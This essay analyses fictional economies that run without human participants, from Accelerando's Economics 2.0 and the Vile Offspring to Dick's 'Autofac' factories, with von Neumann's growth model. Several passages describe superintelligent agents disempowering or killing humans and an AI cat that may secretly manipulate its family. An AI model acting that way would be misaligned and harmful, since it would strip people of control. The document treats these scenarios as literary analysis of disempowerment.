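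Economics 2.0 replaces money with a structure built on what each party wants and how each would experience getting it, so a contract includes the reasons for the trade. This may be Stross's answer to the argument about what planners can't know, since the traders' wants would now be part of the system. The system would also be dangerous for anyone who couldn't follow it. A seller who knew that the shopper would pay up to $9 for her lemon could charge her $8.99. If she couldn't read the seller's side of the contract, she would presumably lose nearly everything she stood to gain from each trade.

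People who don't understand Economics 2.0 could hire someone who does, much as most people with a pension do reasonably well without knowing what trades the fund is making. In the novel the best candidate is Aineko, who started out as Manfred's robot cat and has become more intelligent than any human. Aineko considers all Economics 2.0 transactions inherently untrustworthy, but when Manfred plans an escape from the solar system, he still expects the cat to negotiate with whoever they meet. People can therefore take part in a limited way if a being that understands the system is on their side. However, nobody in the family could tell whether the cat was cheating them, and Manfred mentions that it has been planting his plan in Sirhan's mind.

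The remaining option is to modify the people who trade. According to Sirhan, adding enough extensions to a person to take full advantage of Economics 2.0 breaks up their continuous stream of consciousness and leaves "a journal file of bid/request transactions between various agents", which is no longer a person. The guide for newcomers likewise calls the procedure "dehumanizing cognitive surgery".

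This claim is the hardest to judge, partly because both accounts come from people who have refused the surgery. In the novel, people can also change enormously without dying. Sirhan routinely splits off partial copies of himself to hold several conversations at once, then merges their memories. Manfred spends about twenty years as a flock of pigeons before he returns to a human body. When his former partner, Annette, asks whether he had no curiosity left about his own daughter, he answers that as a bird he had none. He had stopped caring about something that most people would consider central to who he is, yet he was able to return. In Sirhan's account, someone who fully joined Economics 2.0 could not return, because that person would no longer exist.

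If Sirhan is right about this, no human can join, because the one who signs up isn't the one who ends up trading. If he is wrong, the story is about a hard choice that some people might reasonably make. Economics 2.0 is itself becoming obsolete by "Elector", little more than a decade later, so anyone who had given up their mind to join would already have needed to change again.

### Rich people on a planet that others want

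"Elector" takes place on Saturn, where a few million people live on continent-sized platforms that hang from balloons of hot hydrogen. A guide tells newcomers that food, water, air, power, ordinary clothes, housing and monster trucks are free. Money still exists, but newcomers will probably have no skill that anyone would pay for. The society is richer than any they have heard of, but "a poverty-stricken backwater compared to its neighbors".

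Both descriptions can be true. Suppose Saturn and its neighbours each start with an income of 100, and Saturn's grows to 1,000 while the neighbours' grows to 1,000,000. People on Saturn are ten times as rich as before, but their share of total income has fallen from 50% to about 0.1%. The smaller share does them no harm while they buy things their own machines can make. It would be fatal if they had to bid against their neighbours for something in fixed supply, such as Saturn itself.

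The neighbours, the Vile Offspring, are converting the planets into computronium, which is matter that does nothing but compute. They plan to build a Matrioshka brain, named after the Russian nesting dolls, in which shells of computers surround the sun and each runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Mercury, Venus, Mars and the asteroids are already gone. Most people with bodies still live on Earth, where the half-built shells block so much sunlight that plants are dying. Amber thinks the people of Saturn have at most a billion seconds left, or about 32 years.

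The inhabitants of Saturn have free housing and elections, so they suffer only what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, but they could still lose everything at once. Amber expects the Vile Offspring to take the planet without having to outbid anyone, because they no longer use the system in which her people's property means something.

The law gives little protection before that point either. When Amber asks what legal code the bailiffs follow, Sirhan says that nobody bothers to break the law any more because it is so easy to "buy a legal system off the shelf" and obey that. Unlike Butler's Erewhonians, who destroyed their machines, Saturn's authorities keep theirs but prohibit forming a limited liability company. They permit almost anything else that consenting adults want to do. Contracts with anyone who uses Economics 2.0 are legal, but the guide lists them as stupid,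 alongside giving one's bank details to the son of a Nigerian minister.

Sirhan hopes people still have something to sell. The principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. He plans to build a complete archive of human experience and trade it to the new intelligences, much as the managers in *R.U.R.* try to buy their lives with the one manuscript the Robots can't replace.

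His product turns out to be replaceable. A decade later, the Vile Offspring are reconstructing dead people from their writings and their descendants' genes, in great numbers and with startling accuracy. One gram of their hardware can run through every possible experience of a human life in a few minutes, so the wage ceiling applies even to being human. Comparative advantage may still leave a small trade that benefits both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to pay for its upkeep, and a person's upkeep includes atoms that could be used for computing instead.

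The Vile Offspring send these reconstructed people to Saturn, where charities give them bodies and the vote. About a thousand arrive each day when Amber starts campaigning for an evacuation. Later the rate reaches about one a second, enough to double a population of six million in about 70 days. Roughly 80% of the electorate are reconstructions or old-timers from Earth, and they vote for the conservatives, who don't want to leave. Sirhan suspects that the Vile Offspring sent the reconstructions to stop the humans from diverting resources to an escape, though nobody can prove it.

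Amber's side could have proposed taking the vote away from the reconstructions. She rejects this because their society is based on the idea that less competent minds deserve consideration, and her own people are less competent than the Vile Offspring.

### What lives on the alien network

Pamela first uses the name "Vile Offspring" at Sirhan's dinner. She says the transhumanists' name for the posthumans, humanity's "mind children", was too kind. In the violent early phase she describes, the posthumans herded people they considered worthless into places with few resources, then decided that "bullets are cheaper than bread". The exclusion in *Accelerando* therefore starts with competition between firms and later involves deliberate killing. In *Manna*, too, each firm only follows its rivals until a ruling class takes charge.

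Amber doesn't believe her at first, but Amber's own crew has seen what such an economy can lead to. The alien machine they visited was a router connected to an interstellar network, and beyond it they found a ruined Matrioshka brain. Amber thinks most civilisations turn their planets into computers, which develop something like Economics 2.0. She thinks this economy then "eats" the conscious beings who started it, or uses them as currency. When the crew arrived, mindless processes were running more and more slowly in the remains, among what Amber calls "runaway corporate ghosts".

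This also explains why nobody on Earth has met any aliens. Signals take minutes within a star system but years between stars, so an intelligence that depends on fast communication loses too much by leaving home. Most therefore stay near their own star, where competition wipes them out. Amber thinks a few must have escaped, because astronomers can see signs of huge engineering projects in distant galaxies.

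The crew got home with the help of a parasite they call the Slug. Amber compares it to a pyramid scheme crossed with an advance-fee fraud, adapted to the alien economy. The other corporate ghosts had learned to avoid it, so it arranged the crew's passage in return for refuge. When the bailiffs come to Saturn for Aineko, who they believe holds valuable secrets, Pamela hands them the Slug in the body of a cat and dies in the explosion that follows. Amber allows the Slug to double 64 times, which would make about 18 billion billion copies. Aineko predicts a market bubble and crash across the solar system within twelve hours.

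After the crash, Economics 2.0 mutates to defend itself and becomes harder for people to follow, and the old economy doesn't return. The Slug's success also suggests that "trade optimally" was an exaggeration, since perfectly efficient traders ought to be difficult to swindle. Economics 2.0 can easily beat human markets and still have weaknesses that a more experienced parasite can use.

### The start-up behind the book

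Stross came to these ideas through his job. In 1997 he joined Datacash as its first programmer and wrote the software that let British merchants take credit card payments over the internet. In his reply to the seminar, he recalls that the business was growing by 30% a month, which would multiply its size by about 23 in a year. The whole company now relied on code he had written for a demonstration, and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the strength of it.

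Stross began "Lobsters" in 1999 and says that it "was what I did instead of having a nervous breakdown". He wanted to explain to outsiders what it felt like to be inside the dot-com bubble. He left the company in 2000 and took another four years to finish the book. Much of what seems cosmic in it is recognisable from office life, including a system that grows faster than its maker can understand and the fear of joining late.

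Stross says he doesn't understand money and isn't sure that anybody does. He wonders whether the housing bubble would have happened if people had bought houses with a separate "slow" money that couldn't be exchanged directly for ordinary money. He answers that "Idiots are ingenious," so some clever financier would have found a way around the barrier.

### Whether finance can devour its creators

The economist John Quiggin argues in *Money makes singularity* (John Q, 2009) that money already produces events like the singularity Stross describes. In a hyperinflation, people expect prices to rise, which makes prices rise faster, until they double every day. After twenty days at that rate, something that cost $1 costs over a million. A depression is the same kind of spiral in reverse, in which goods go unsold because the people who want them have no money. Quiggin thinks *Accelerando* retells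 the story of Frankenstein's monster, with law and corporate finance now producing the creatures that have the power to devour their makers.

Commenters on the post agreed. One, Henry, quoted a line in which a character wonders whether intelligent life is only "a stepping-stone in the evolution of corporate instruments". Another, Brad Holden, read the book as a story about truly efficient markets and rational agents that humans can't compete with. Textbook economics often assumes such traders as a simplification, and Stross asks what would happen to everyone else if they existed.

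The comparison with hyperinflation is weaker than it first looks. Hyperinflations end, as John Q himself notes, and people replace the worthless currency with a new one. They can do this because they still grow the food and run the factories. In *Accelerando* the new traders have the factories as well. Corporate finance on its own could ruin people, but taking Mercury apart requires machines that can build more machines.

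He also simplifies the origin of the Vile Offspring, describing them as programs that Manfred designed to exploit financial markets and that became self-aware. The later stories give them a more mixed ancestry. Pamela counts them among the posthumans, while Gianni, a politician and economic theorist, says they were never really human. If they descend from uploaded people as well as from companies, some of the blame belongs to humans who chose to keep upgrading themselves.

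### The case for staying out

Marszalski reads the novel as a dystopia whose practical lesson is that people should accept some of the new enhancements but keep out of Economics 2.0. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution", which warns that competition could select for beings who work all the time and enjoy nothing. Humour, love, games and conversation take up time and energy, so minds without them might outcompete minds that have them. The result could be a very rich civilisation that has gradually eliminated every kind of being that people care about. Economics 2.0 fits this warning well because it turns a person into a record of transactions.

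The plot is evidence against Marszalski's further claim that energy and computing power are no longer scarce in Stross's posthuman economy. Minds that had all the computing power they wanted would have no reason to dismantle Earth, and Amber blames the collapse of alien civilisations on competition for resources. Manfred was right that machines would make ordinary goods nearly free. But his successors can always use more computing power, so matter became scarce instead, including the ground people live on.

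The practical lesson has a problem too. Marszalski likens the Saturn colony to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making power, which could in principle stop the competition. Saturn's government has no such power. It can keep its citizens from forming companies, but it can't make the Vile Offspring leave the planet alone, and its voters have just rejected the party that wanted to flee. Even running a refuge depends on outside help, since the city's chief executive is the cat Aineko, who does the job because it chooses to associate with humans.

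## Factories and robots that carry on without their makers

The corporate remnants on the alien network in *Accelerando* have outlived whoever set them up, and other writers have made machines like these their main subject. To keep the machines going, a writer has to give them materials, a means of repair and something to do. An economy also needs someone or something to decide how scarce things are used, and in a market, whoever decides must also be able to trade one thing for another.

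### A house that keeps to its timetable

Ray Bradbury's *August 2026*, a 1950 short story better known by its subtitle, "There Will Come Soft Rains", follows one day in Allendale, California, where a nuclear explosion has left only one house standing. At breakfast time the stove produces eight eggs, eight pieces of toast, sixteen slices of bacon, two coffees and two glasses of milk, about right for the couple and two children who lived there. All that remains of the family is four silhouettes on the scorched outer wall. LitCharts' *There Will Come Soft Rains* describes the house's small cleaning machines, which collect dirt and carry it to an incinerator chute.

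The house can sweep its own floors, but it can't get more food or water, and eight eggs a day would empty most kitchens within a week. That night a falling branch starts a fire. The house fights it until the reserve water runs out, after days of filling baths and washing dishes for nobody. Anyone able to choose would have saved the water, but the house follows a routine and can't compare a bath with a fire. In a passage that EBSCO quotes, Bradbury compares this routine to a religious ritual that continues although "the gods had gone away".

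The only trace of an economy in Ray Bradbury's story is an announcement that the insurance and the water, gas and light bills are due. *There Will Come Soft Rains* (2026), an essay posted on the date when the story takes place, highlights this announcement. Paying a bill requires a customer and a company to collect the money, and a nuclear bomb has removed both.

### The factories in "Autofac"

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in November 1955. In the text reproduced on Fandom's *Autofac (short story)* page, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics has assigned a worldwide network of automatic factories to supply people during the Total Global Conflict. Five years later the war is over, but it has destroyed the knowledge of how to give the factories new instructions. Driverless trucks still bring food, clothing, medical supplies, radios and even microscopes to the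 settlements.

The settlers live fairly well, while people trying to rebuild a town beyond the factories' reach are gaunt and have almost no tools. The settlers still want to run industry themselves, and they fear what the network is doing to the planet. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but the network as a whole has no limit and has already used up half a dozen basic minerals.

O'Neill, a visitor from the Chicago area, knows the factories better than almost anyone. He and two local men, Perine and Morrison, try to communicate with them. First they smash a delivery, but the truck radios the factory and unloads an identical one. They put the new cartons back on the truck, and it tips them off as fast as they can load them. Then they drink some of the milk where the truck can see them, spit it out and curse. The truck gives them a form with boxes for every ordinary defect, such as sour,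 cracked or bent.

O'Neill tells Morrison not to tick any of the boxes, because the factory would test the milk for whichever defect he ticked, find nothing and ignore the complaint. Instead Morrison writes that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". The word is meaningless, so the factory has no test for it and has to send a representative, a machine that talks in the recorded voice of an Institute technician.

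O'Neill tries to raise the real subject by defining the made-up word "pizzled" as the condition of a product made when no one needs it. The representative replies that people do need milk, since its original instructions list milk as essential and there is no other source. When O'Neill says they would rather go without, it calls this contrary to the tapes. It finally says that the network will shut down when its output "merely duplicates outside production". Its sampling has found no outside production, so the factories will carry on.

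This looks like a sensible rule for a situation that never arose, though Morrison calls it a paradox that the designers rigged. If private dairies had reopened after the war, the network could have withdrawn without anyone going hungry. But the network has all the equipment for making milk, the cows are dead, and its mines are taking the ore that people would need to build anything of their own. The settlers therefore can't meet the condition for shutting down the factories while the factories are still running.

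People in the settlements are still customers of a sort. They place orders and complain about the quality, but they pay nothing and can't refuse the goods. A dairy notices when a customer stops buying its milk, but the network uses its instructions to determine what people need.

### The quarrel over tungsten

The settlers end the meeting by beating the representative to pieces. A repair team collects every fragment and leaves, and an identical representative comes in. It tells them that destroying network equipment is against human interests because raw materials are dangerously low. The shortage gives O'Neill his next idea.

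The settlers study their back orders to work out which elements each factory lacks. Perine points out that this is risky because many complicated products contain the same elements. The settlers conclude that Detroit and Pittsburgh are both short of tungsten and that the factories' search areas overlap in at least one place. They strip the metal from cutting tools, surgical instruments, magnets and switches, and leave it in a heap the same distance from both factories.

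In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", machines from the Pittsburgh factory are the first to find a pile of tungsten, and they have loaded nearly all of it when a machine from Detroit rams the leading cart. Both factories send reinforcements, then weapons, and begin to line up allies. The Kansas City factory, which supplies the human settlement, suspends all shipments until further notice.

In a market, two firms that were both short of tungsten would bid for it. The price would rise until one of them decided to use a different metal or make fewer drills. Dick's factories have no prices and nothing to pay with, and the Institute that might have settled the matter is gone. Earlier in the story O'Neill watches one factory's exploration crew drive straight past another's ore carts without reacting, apparently because they are after different things. Once two factories need the same heap, each can only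 take it or lose it. (They do manage to form alliances, which must involve some kind of agreement, and Dick doesn't explain how.)

Before the war, the network is an economy in a limited sense. It divides scarce ore among goods that people use, as a central planner would, but the planners have gone and nobody can revise the plan.

### The seeds under Kansas City

Thirteen months later the settlers have to provide for themselves. They wear coarse homemade cloth, grow poor wheat and travel in horse-drawn carts or in a few trucks converted to run on wood. O'Neill and the others watch a flying bomb from San Francisco follow a damaged ore cart through the entrance of the Kansas City factory and explode. O'Neill looks back at the settlement and asks whether this is what they wanted.

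O'Neill and Morrison climb down into the wreck to look for usable machinery. The upper levels have melted into slag, but a sealed level at the bottom is still running. It is shooting small capsules out of a nozzle hidden in the rocks, at varying angles so that they land at different distances. O'Neill picks up a broken one and finds machines smaller than ants already at work inside. In a capsule that landed earlier, the machines have almost finished a miniature copy of the factory. O'Neill wonders whether some capsules are fast enough to leave the Earth.

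Dick ends the story there, without saying what the new factories will do. If they follow the old rule, the settlers' wheat and rough cloth might finally count as outside production, and the milk would presumably start arriving again.

Philip K. Dick Fans records two interpretations of "Autofac". The writer Thomas Disch called it one of the earliest ecological warnings in science fiction, which fits the story's vanishing minerals. Dick wrote in 1976 that he had instead been thinking that fully automated factories might begin to show "the instinct for survival" that living things have. The plot doesn't strictly need an instinct, because a factory ordered to deliver milk and keep itself in repair has to avoid destruction to carry out those orders. Engineers who expected bombing might also have planned for a factory that had to start again from a capsule.

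### Pohl's factories and the end of advertising

Unlike Dick's factories, which make what their instructions count as necessities, Frederik Pohl's make things nobody needs. Pohl introduced them in "The Wizards of Pung's Corners" (1958). According to Science Fiction Ruminations' *Future Media Short Story Review* (2022), his American planners scatter industry as widely as possible so that it can survive a nuclear war. The factories dig their own raw materials, so an enemy has no supply lines to cut, and a failing factory passes its duties to another. They are supposed to detect whether the country is at war and change their output to match. Devices called "wobblators" produce new designs at random, and having few people around helps keep the designs secret.

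After the war the factories pour out novelties, and advertisers have to make people want them. One advertiser, Coglan, says that a research department exists to keep the customer "reasonably dissatisfied". He arrives in Pung's Corners, a small town that has cut itself off from television, where he drugs the water and broadcasts subliminal messages. A resistance led by Jack Tighe, a retired advertising executive, defeats him and then the US Army, whose weapons are too complicated to use. Tighe becomes President.

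In the sequel, "The Waging of the Peace" (August 1959, according to Telltale Books' *The Waging of the Peace*), Tighe has banned advertising and every sales technique. Bill Cossett, a car dealer, asks him to relax the ban but ends up in the forces besieging the underground National Electro-Mech factory. The factory inundates Cossett with new Buicks, according to Worlds Without End's *GMRC Review*.

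Busman, the business manager in *R.U.R.*, claimed that demand controlled the output. In Pohl's America, advertisers try to raise demand to match output, so car production continues when the advertising stops. A carmaker with human owners would cut production because unsold cars cost it money. Pohl's factory apparently loses nothing on them, since it mines its own materials and answers to no one. Unlike Bradbury's house, it does choose what to make, but information from buyers doesn't affect the choice.

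The soldiers can't destroy the factory, which adapts to each attack. Its trucks are so well defended that stopping them uses up scarce ammunition. Tighe's secretary suggests getting in disguised as raw materials, and Cossett and his colleagues do so and cut off the supply. They are celebrating with a picnic near the exit when another truck comes out. It contains shiny floating objects that the factory has made from force fields, without any materials, and nobody will be able to get rid of the old models.

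Pohl's joke depends on an impossibility, or at least an omission, because a factory working with force fields would still need energy, and the soldiers could attack its energy supply. Dick's settlers also attack the supply of materials, which would be a good plan against a real factory. A machine can repair a broken drill, but it can't make tungsten, which is an element. It has to find more or recover what it has used, which is presumably why Dick's repair teams pick up every scrap.

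### Copies with mistakes in them

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs to copy itself. It has to carry a description of itself, follow that description to build the new machine, and then put a copy of the description inside. It must also be able to make every part, including the parts of the tools that make the parts. A factory that can make 9,999 of the 10,000 kinds of component it needs will run only until the one it can't make wears out. Čapek's Robots die out for a similar reason once the recipe for making them is gone.

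If a machine miscopies its description, its offspring are built differently and pass the mistake on. Most mistakes will be harmful, but occasionally one helps a machine make more copies, and that version spreads. Biological evolution works the same way, and factories evolve like this in James P. Hogan's novel *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983).

An alien civilisation sends out automatic ships to find resources, set up factories and ship goods home. Radiation from an exploding star damages one of these ships, and about a million years ago it lands on Saturn's moon Titan with corrupted instructions. It builds faulty factories, which produce faulty robots. The robots compete for materials, and some dismantle others to get them. When people reach Titan in the twenty-first century, they find a landscape of machines that behave like plants and animals, along with intelligent robots who live in kingdoms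 similar to those of medieval Europe and revere a creator called the Lifemaker.

The aliens never get their goods, and there is reason to expect this in general, because factories that stop serving their makers spread faster as long as there is room to grow. Suppose a factory spends half its effort on cargo for its makers, and its line doubles every two years. A copying error deletes the cargo instructions from another factory, whose line then doubles every year. After twenty years the first has about a thousand descendants and the second about a million. Dick's seeds would face the same problem over enough generations, unless the network checks its own instructions as strictly as it checks the milk.

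Hogan's machines evolve minds like ours, which helps the story but is far from guaranteed. In Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), machines abandoned on a distant planet also evolve by fighting one another, but the winners are swarms of tiny, simple devices, and the more complicated machines have died out.

Titan's machines are more like an ecosystem than an economy. They get better at using scarce materials, but a machine that eats another gives it nothing in return. Property and exchange appear only among the intelligent robots. The people from Earth bring their own economic ideas, and a corporation behind the expedition hopes to use Titan's factories for its own benefit.

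### Robots that own companies

The robots in Charles Stross's *Saturn's Children* (2008) inherit the human economy. People designed them as workers, servants and companions, then died out without making them legal persons. The law therefore still treats robots as property, and no human is left to change it.

Companies are legal persons, though, and a company doesn't die when its shareholders do. A robot can therefore be free if it controls the company that owns it. The narrator, Freya, is free in this way. She is one of a line of robots made as lovers for humans, and she first woke after no humans were left. Richer robots, the aristos, own others outright and keep them obedient with implanted control chips.

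In *Accelerando*, Manfred Macx's web of companies used the same legal fact to hide from creditors. For Freya, it prevents slavery, but the protection is fragile, since a company that owns a robot can presumably go bankrupt and have its assets sold. The old owners, humans, could also come back. Robots find it almost impossible to disobey a human, so whoever got hold of a living one could command everybody else, and some of the rich are trying to find one.

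*Neptune's Brood* (2013), set thousands of years later, extends the system to hundreds of stars. Matt Hilliard's review in Strange Horizons explains the novel's three kinds of money. Fast money is cash issued by a planet's government. Medium money stands for assets such as property, which take time to sell. Neither is much use between stars, because the cash may be worthless and the property may have been destroyed by the time anyone arrives to claim it.

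Slow money is backed by the wealth of a whole star system, and a payment counts only when a third system has signed it. Suppose a buyer, a seller and a bank are each ten light years from the other two. The payment takes ten years to reach the seller, who sends it to the bank, and the signed copy comes back after another twenty, for a total of thirty years. But holders can be fairly sure that the value of slow money won't collapse before they hear about it, so it suits debts that last for centuries.

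Debt is everywhere in the novel. Krina, its narrator, is a copy of an earlier mind and was born owing her "mother" the cost of making her, with interest. She paid it off after decades of work. Founding a colony is so expensive that the new star system is left in debt to the one that founded it, and it can hope to repay that debt only by founding colonies of its own and charging them.

Suppose each colony founds two more to pay its debt. After ten rounds there are 2,047 colonies, and the 1,024 in the newest round haven't collected from anyone. More than half the colonies are always waiting for payment from stars that nobody has reached yet. In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the thirty-sixth round would run out of stars. The arrangement resembles a pyramid scheme, except that the newest participants do receive a planet.

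Stross's robots therefore have a real economy, with owners, prices, contracts and courts of some kind, but most of them fare badly in it. Hilliard describes Krina's world as grim and heartless, with wealth and power moving towards whoever controls the financial system. An economy without people can exclude its own members, much as the economies in the earlier stories exclude humans. An enslaved robot, for example, works but can't manage its own life, own anything or choose what to buy. Hilliard also notes that the expansion into space, which the novel celebrates, would probably stop without the debts. He thinks Stross avoids this difficulty by ending with a technical breakthrough that destroys slow money but lets space travel continue.

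His main complaint is that the robots are too human. They eat with their mouths and have a sex drive, although they reproduce by copying files. Krina describes her eyes' self-cleaning cycle and then says that she wept. The criticism is fair for a novel set so far in the future, but these human traits also make its economy possible. Krina has reasons to want money because she wants much the same things as a person, whereas Čapek's ordinary Robots want nothing and would have no use for it.

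Factories may not need human feelings to value one thing over another, however. Dick's factories have none, but each has a task, and that is enough to make tungsten worth more to a factory than a metal it has plenty of. If Detroit had spare copper and needed tungsten, and Pittsburgh had spare tungsten and needed copper, both could deliver more goods by swapping. Each would have to accept that the other owned its metal until it was paid for, and know what would happen if one of them took the metal and sent nothing back. Stross's robots got those rules from human company law, but the Institute of Applied Cybernetics gave Dick's factories territories and no way to trade between them.

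## Whether an automated economy needs people to buy its output

Dick's factories deliver milk that nobody pays for, and the companies in *Accelerando* trade with one another, so neither needs a human customer. An obvious objection to such stories is that somebody has to buy what the machines make, and people without wages can't. An economy that dismissed all its workers would then soon have to shut its factories too. In 1954 two writers, one in Poland and one in the United States, wrote comedies about this problem.

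### Lem's full warehouses

The Polish writer is Stanisław Lem, whose hero Ijon Tichy travels from planet to planet. Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* dates the story's first appearance to 1954 and gives its English title as "Phools." The American edition of *The Star Diaries* omitted the story, which later appeared in a companion volume, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Memoirs of a Space Traveler*.

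The Phools are factory owners, priests and workers. The owners install machines that do the workers' jobs, and the workers, now without wages, starve beside warehouses full of goods that the owners can't sell. Nobody will force the owners to do anything about this, because the Phools' law treats free initiative as sacred. Instead the owners and priests commission a machine to restore order and give it absolute power over the country.

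In Lem's *Diarios de las estrellas* (Spanish translation, 1979), the Machine runs day and night for a week and then releases a crowd of small black automata, which go to every warehouse on the planet, politely ask for various products and pay without complaint. Within a week the warehouses are empty and the owners congratulate themselves on their purchase. The automata dress in brocade, grease their axles with beauty cream, smoke tobacco and shed synthetic tears over the sad parts of books. They even eat delicacies, although they run on electricity and get no benefit from food.

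The automata have given the owners buyers, but the workers still need food, are as angry as before, and talk more and more violently. Lem doesn't explain where the automata get their money, but a machine with absolute power could presumably print it or tax the owners.

The Machine then collects marble, copper and gold, builds a magnificent palace and invites everyone in. It turns those who enter into shiny discs, which the automata lay out in patterns on the fields, because this is what the Machine understands by order. The owners protest, but the Machine replies that everyone went in voluntarily, and they conclude that it has broken no law. They are also pleased to be rid of so many dangerous workers. The Machine then offers to fetch anyone whom a neighbour names, and in a single night most of the owners have one another taken away. By now the Machine uses materials and labour for its own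 purpose, and the Phools' spending has no effect on it.

### The poor who have to consume

The American story is Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague", in which robots produce so much that the government makes everyone use up a quota of goods. Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018) describes how the poor have to get through enormous mansions, luxury cars and more food than they can eat, while the rich are allowed to live in one-room houses. Morey Fry works only one day a week because consuming takes up the rest of his time. His wife, Cherry, comes from a well-off family that had very little to consume, and she finds his way of life hard to bear. According to Ansible's *Midas World*, a review of Pohl's later collection of the story and its sequels, the Ration Board obliges Morey to shower her with jewellery.

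*Lessons from science fiction* (Ryder, 2022) describes how Morey finds a way out by adjusting his household robots to consume for him. The butler, in his sports clothes, hits a golf ball against a wall until it wears out, then starts on another. Morey wonders what the robots get from this and fits them with "satisfaction circuits", which reward them for wearing things out. Scientists declare him a genius, and the authorities decide to give every family member a robot double.

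Most people, including Pohl, did not find the premise believable. The writer Barry Malzberg, quoted in The Sinister Science (2021), a blog on the science fiction of the period, says the idea came from *Galaxy*'s editor, Horace Gold, who offered it to almost all his regular contributors. They told him it lacked all credibility, and Pohl finally wrote the story because that was less trouble than resisting Gold. Reviewing it in 1957, Damon Knight asked why Morey doesn't just flush the goods down the drain, and thought somebody should have thought of using the robots thirty pages earlier.

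Another objection, in *Rent Seeking in SF* (2025), is that a market would not behave like this. If nobody wanted the goods, firms would go bankrupt, plants would stand idle and prices would fall. Pohl's economy needs a government that keeps the factories running at full capacity and then deals with the results.

The warehouses in Lem's story are full because hungry people have no money, and cutting production would leave the Phools as hungry as before. The people in Pohl's story have more than they want, so their factories could make half as much and everyone would be happier. A lack of buyers is a serious problem only in Lem's story.

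The satisfaction circuits are Pohl's best idea. Čapek's ordinary Robots want nothing, and Lem's automata gain nothing from their delicacies. If Morey's robots really enjoy wearing out golf balls, the output benefits somebody, though the circuits may only steer their behaviour. Morey also sees that satisfied robots work harder and so make more goods "which they can be made to want". Ryder asks what is left for humans when robots both produce and consume.

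Pohl answered in the sequels of the 1980s. According to Ansible, the robots become more human as their circuits develop, until they can vote and one runs for Congress. The job centre retrains an unemployed farm robot as a mugger because the few people still living in cities want crowds around them. In the last story, a human couple move into an all-robot apartment block, and the neighbours, worried about the tone of the place, get rid of them through a polite campaign.

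### An economy of 100 units

To put the objection in numbers, suppose an economy makes 100 units of goods a year, including the fuel and spare parts its machines use up. Firms pay 60 units' worth of wages, and the workers spend it all. The owners' households buy 20 units, firms buy 15 units of new machinery, and fuel and parts make up the remaining 5, so every unit has a buyer. Now machines take over every job and wages fall to 0. The factories can still make 100 units, but the people who bought 60 of them have no money.

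As on the island with one firm, the money saved on wages goes to the owners. It could replace the workers' spending in four ways:

| Buyer | Before | Owners live lavishly | Firms invest | State supports ex-workers | Machines use more fuel and parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers or ex-workers | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Owners' households | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| New machinery | 15 | 15 | 75 | 15 | 15 |
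| Fuel and parts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The government in *Player Piano* uses taxes and payments, as in the fifth column, which is the only one where the ex-workers get anything. The last column shows why the machines' needs can't fill the whole gap. Firms will replace workers who cost 60 only if the machines cost less than that to run. Here the machines cost an extra 40, so the gap closes only if the owners spend the 20 that the firms save.

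If no replacement appears and the owners hold the extra 60 as cash, firms sell only 40 units. A firm with more than half its capacity idle has no reason to buy new machinery, so another 15 units go unsold. That leaves the 20 units the owners buy and a little fuel, so the economy settles at about 21 units, roughly a fifth of what it could make.

If everything became 60% cheaper, the 40 that owners and firms still spend would buy all 100 units. But buyers who expect prices to fall tend to wait, and firms that borrowed money still owe the same amount when their goods sell for less, so many fail before prices have fallen far enough. John Q points out that only an economy that uses money can have this kind of depression. A farmer who barters wheat for shoes sells and buys at the same time, whereas someone who sells for cash can hold on to it. Even if prices fell by the full 60%, former workers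 with no money still couldn't buy anything.

Individual firms have little reason to keep workers for the sake of the economy as a whole. Suppose the 100 units come from 100 equal firms, each paying 0.6 in wages, and each workforce spreads its spending evenly over all of them. A firm that dismisses its workers saves 0.6 and loses about 0.006 in sales, while the other 99 firms lose the rest. Each firm can therefore gain by dismissing its staff even if it expects the slump.

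### Von Neumann's economy without consumers

In the column where firms invest, firms that buy 75 units of machinery can make far more than 100 units the next year, and somebody has to buy that output too. John von Neumann presented a model in Princeton in 1932, published in 1937, of an economy in which this cycle of investment and growth can continue indefinitely.

A small version needs only two goods, machines and fuel. To keep the sums easy, every machine wears out after a year.

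- A machine works uses 1 machine and 2 tonnes of fuel, and a year later has made 4 machines.
- A fuel plant uses 1 machine and 2 tonnes of fuel, and a year later has made 8 tonnes of fuel.

The economy starts with 2 machines and 4 tonnes of fuel, shared equally between one works and one plant. After a year it has 4 machines and 8 tonnes, exactly enough to run two works and two plants. It doubles every year, so after ten years it has 2,048 machines.

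The economy also has a working market. The same inputs produce either 4 machines or 8 tonnes of fuel, so one machine should cost as much as two tonnes. At the end of the first year the works has 4 machines, keeps 2 for its own expansion and sells 2 to the fuel plant. The plant has 8 tonnes, keeps 4 and sells 4 to the works. Two machines are worth four tonnes, so each side's sale pays for its purchase and nothing is left over. Each doubles its money every year by selling to the other, and no household buys anything.

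Von Neumann's own model allows any number of goods and any number of ways to make them. He proved, under some technical conditions, that there is a fastest rate at which the whole system can grow in fixed proportions, and that there are prices at which the interest rate equals this growth rate. At those prices, every process in use just covers its costs, and any process that would lose money is not used.

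His economy included workers, but he treated them much like the machines. They consumed necessities and supplied labour, and all income above those necessities was reinvested. If machines can supply the labour, the model still works without the workers and their food. Growth without consumers is therefore logically coherent, and anyone who claims that production must in the end serve human buyers has to argue for it on grounds other than mathematics.

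Consumers are a handicap in this model, as cargo was for Hogan's factories. Suppose people take a quarter of each year's output in the two-good economy. An output of 4 machines and 8 tonnes then leaves 3 machines and 6 tonnes to reinvest, so the economy grows by half each year instead of doubling. After ten years it is about 58 times its original size, compared with 1,024 times for an economy that reinvests everything. If the two economies had to bid for the same land, the one that supported people would have about an eighteenth of the other's resources to bid with.

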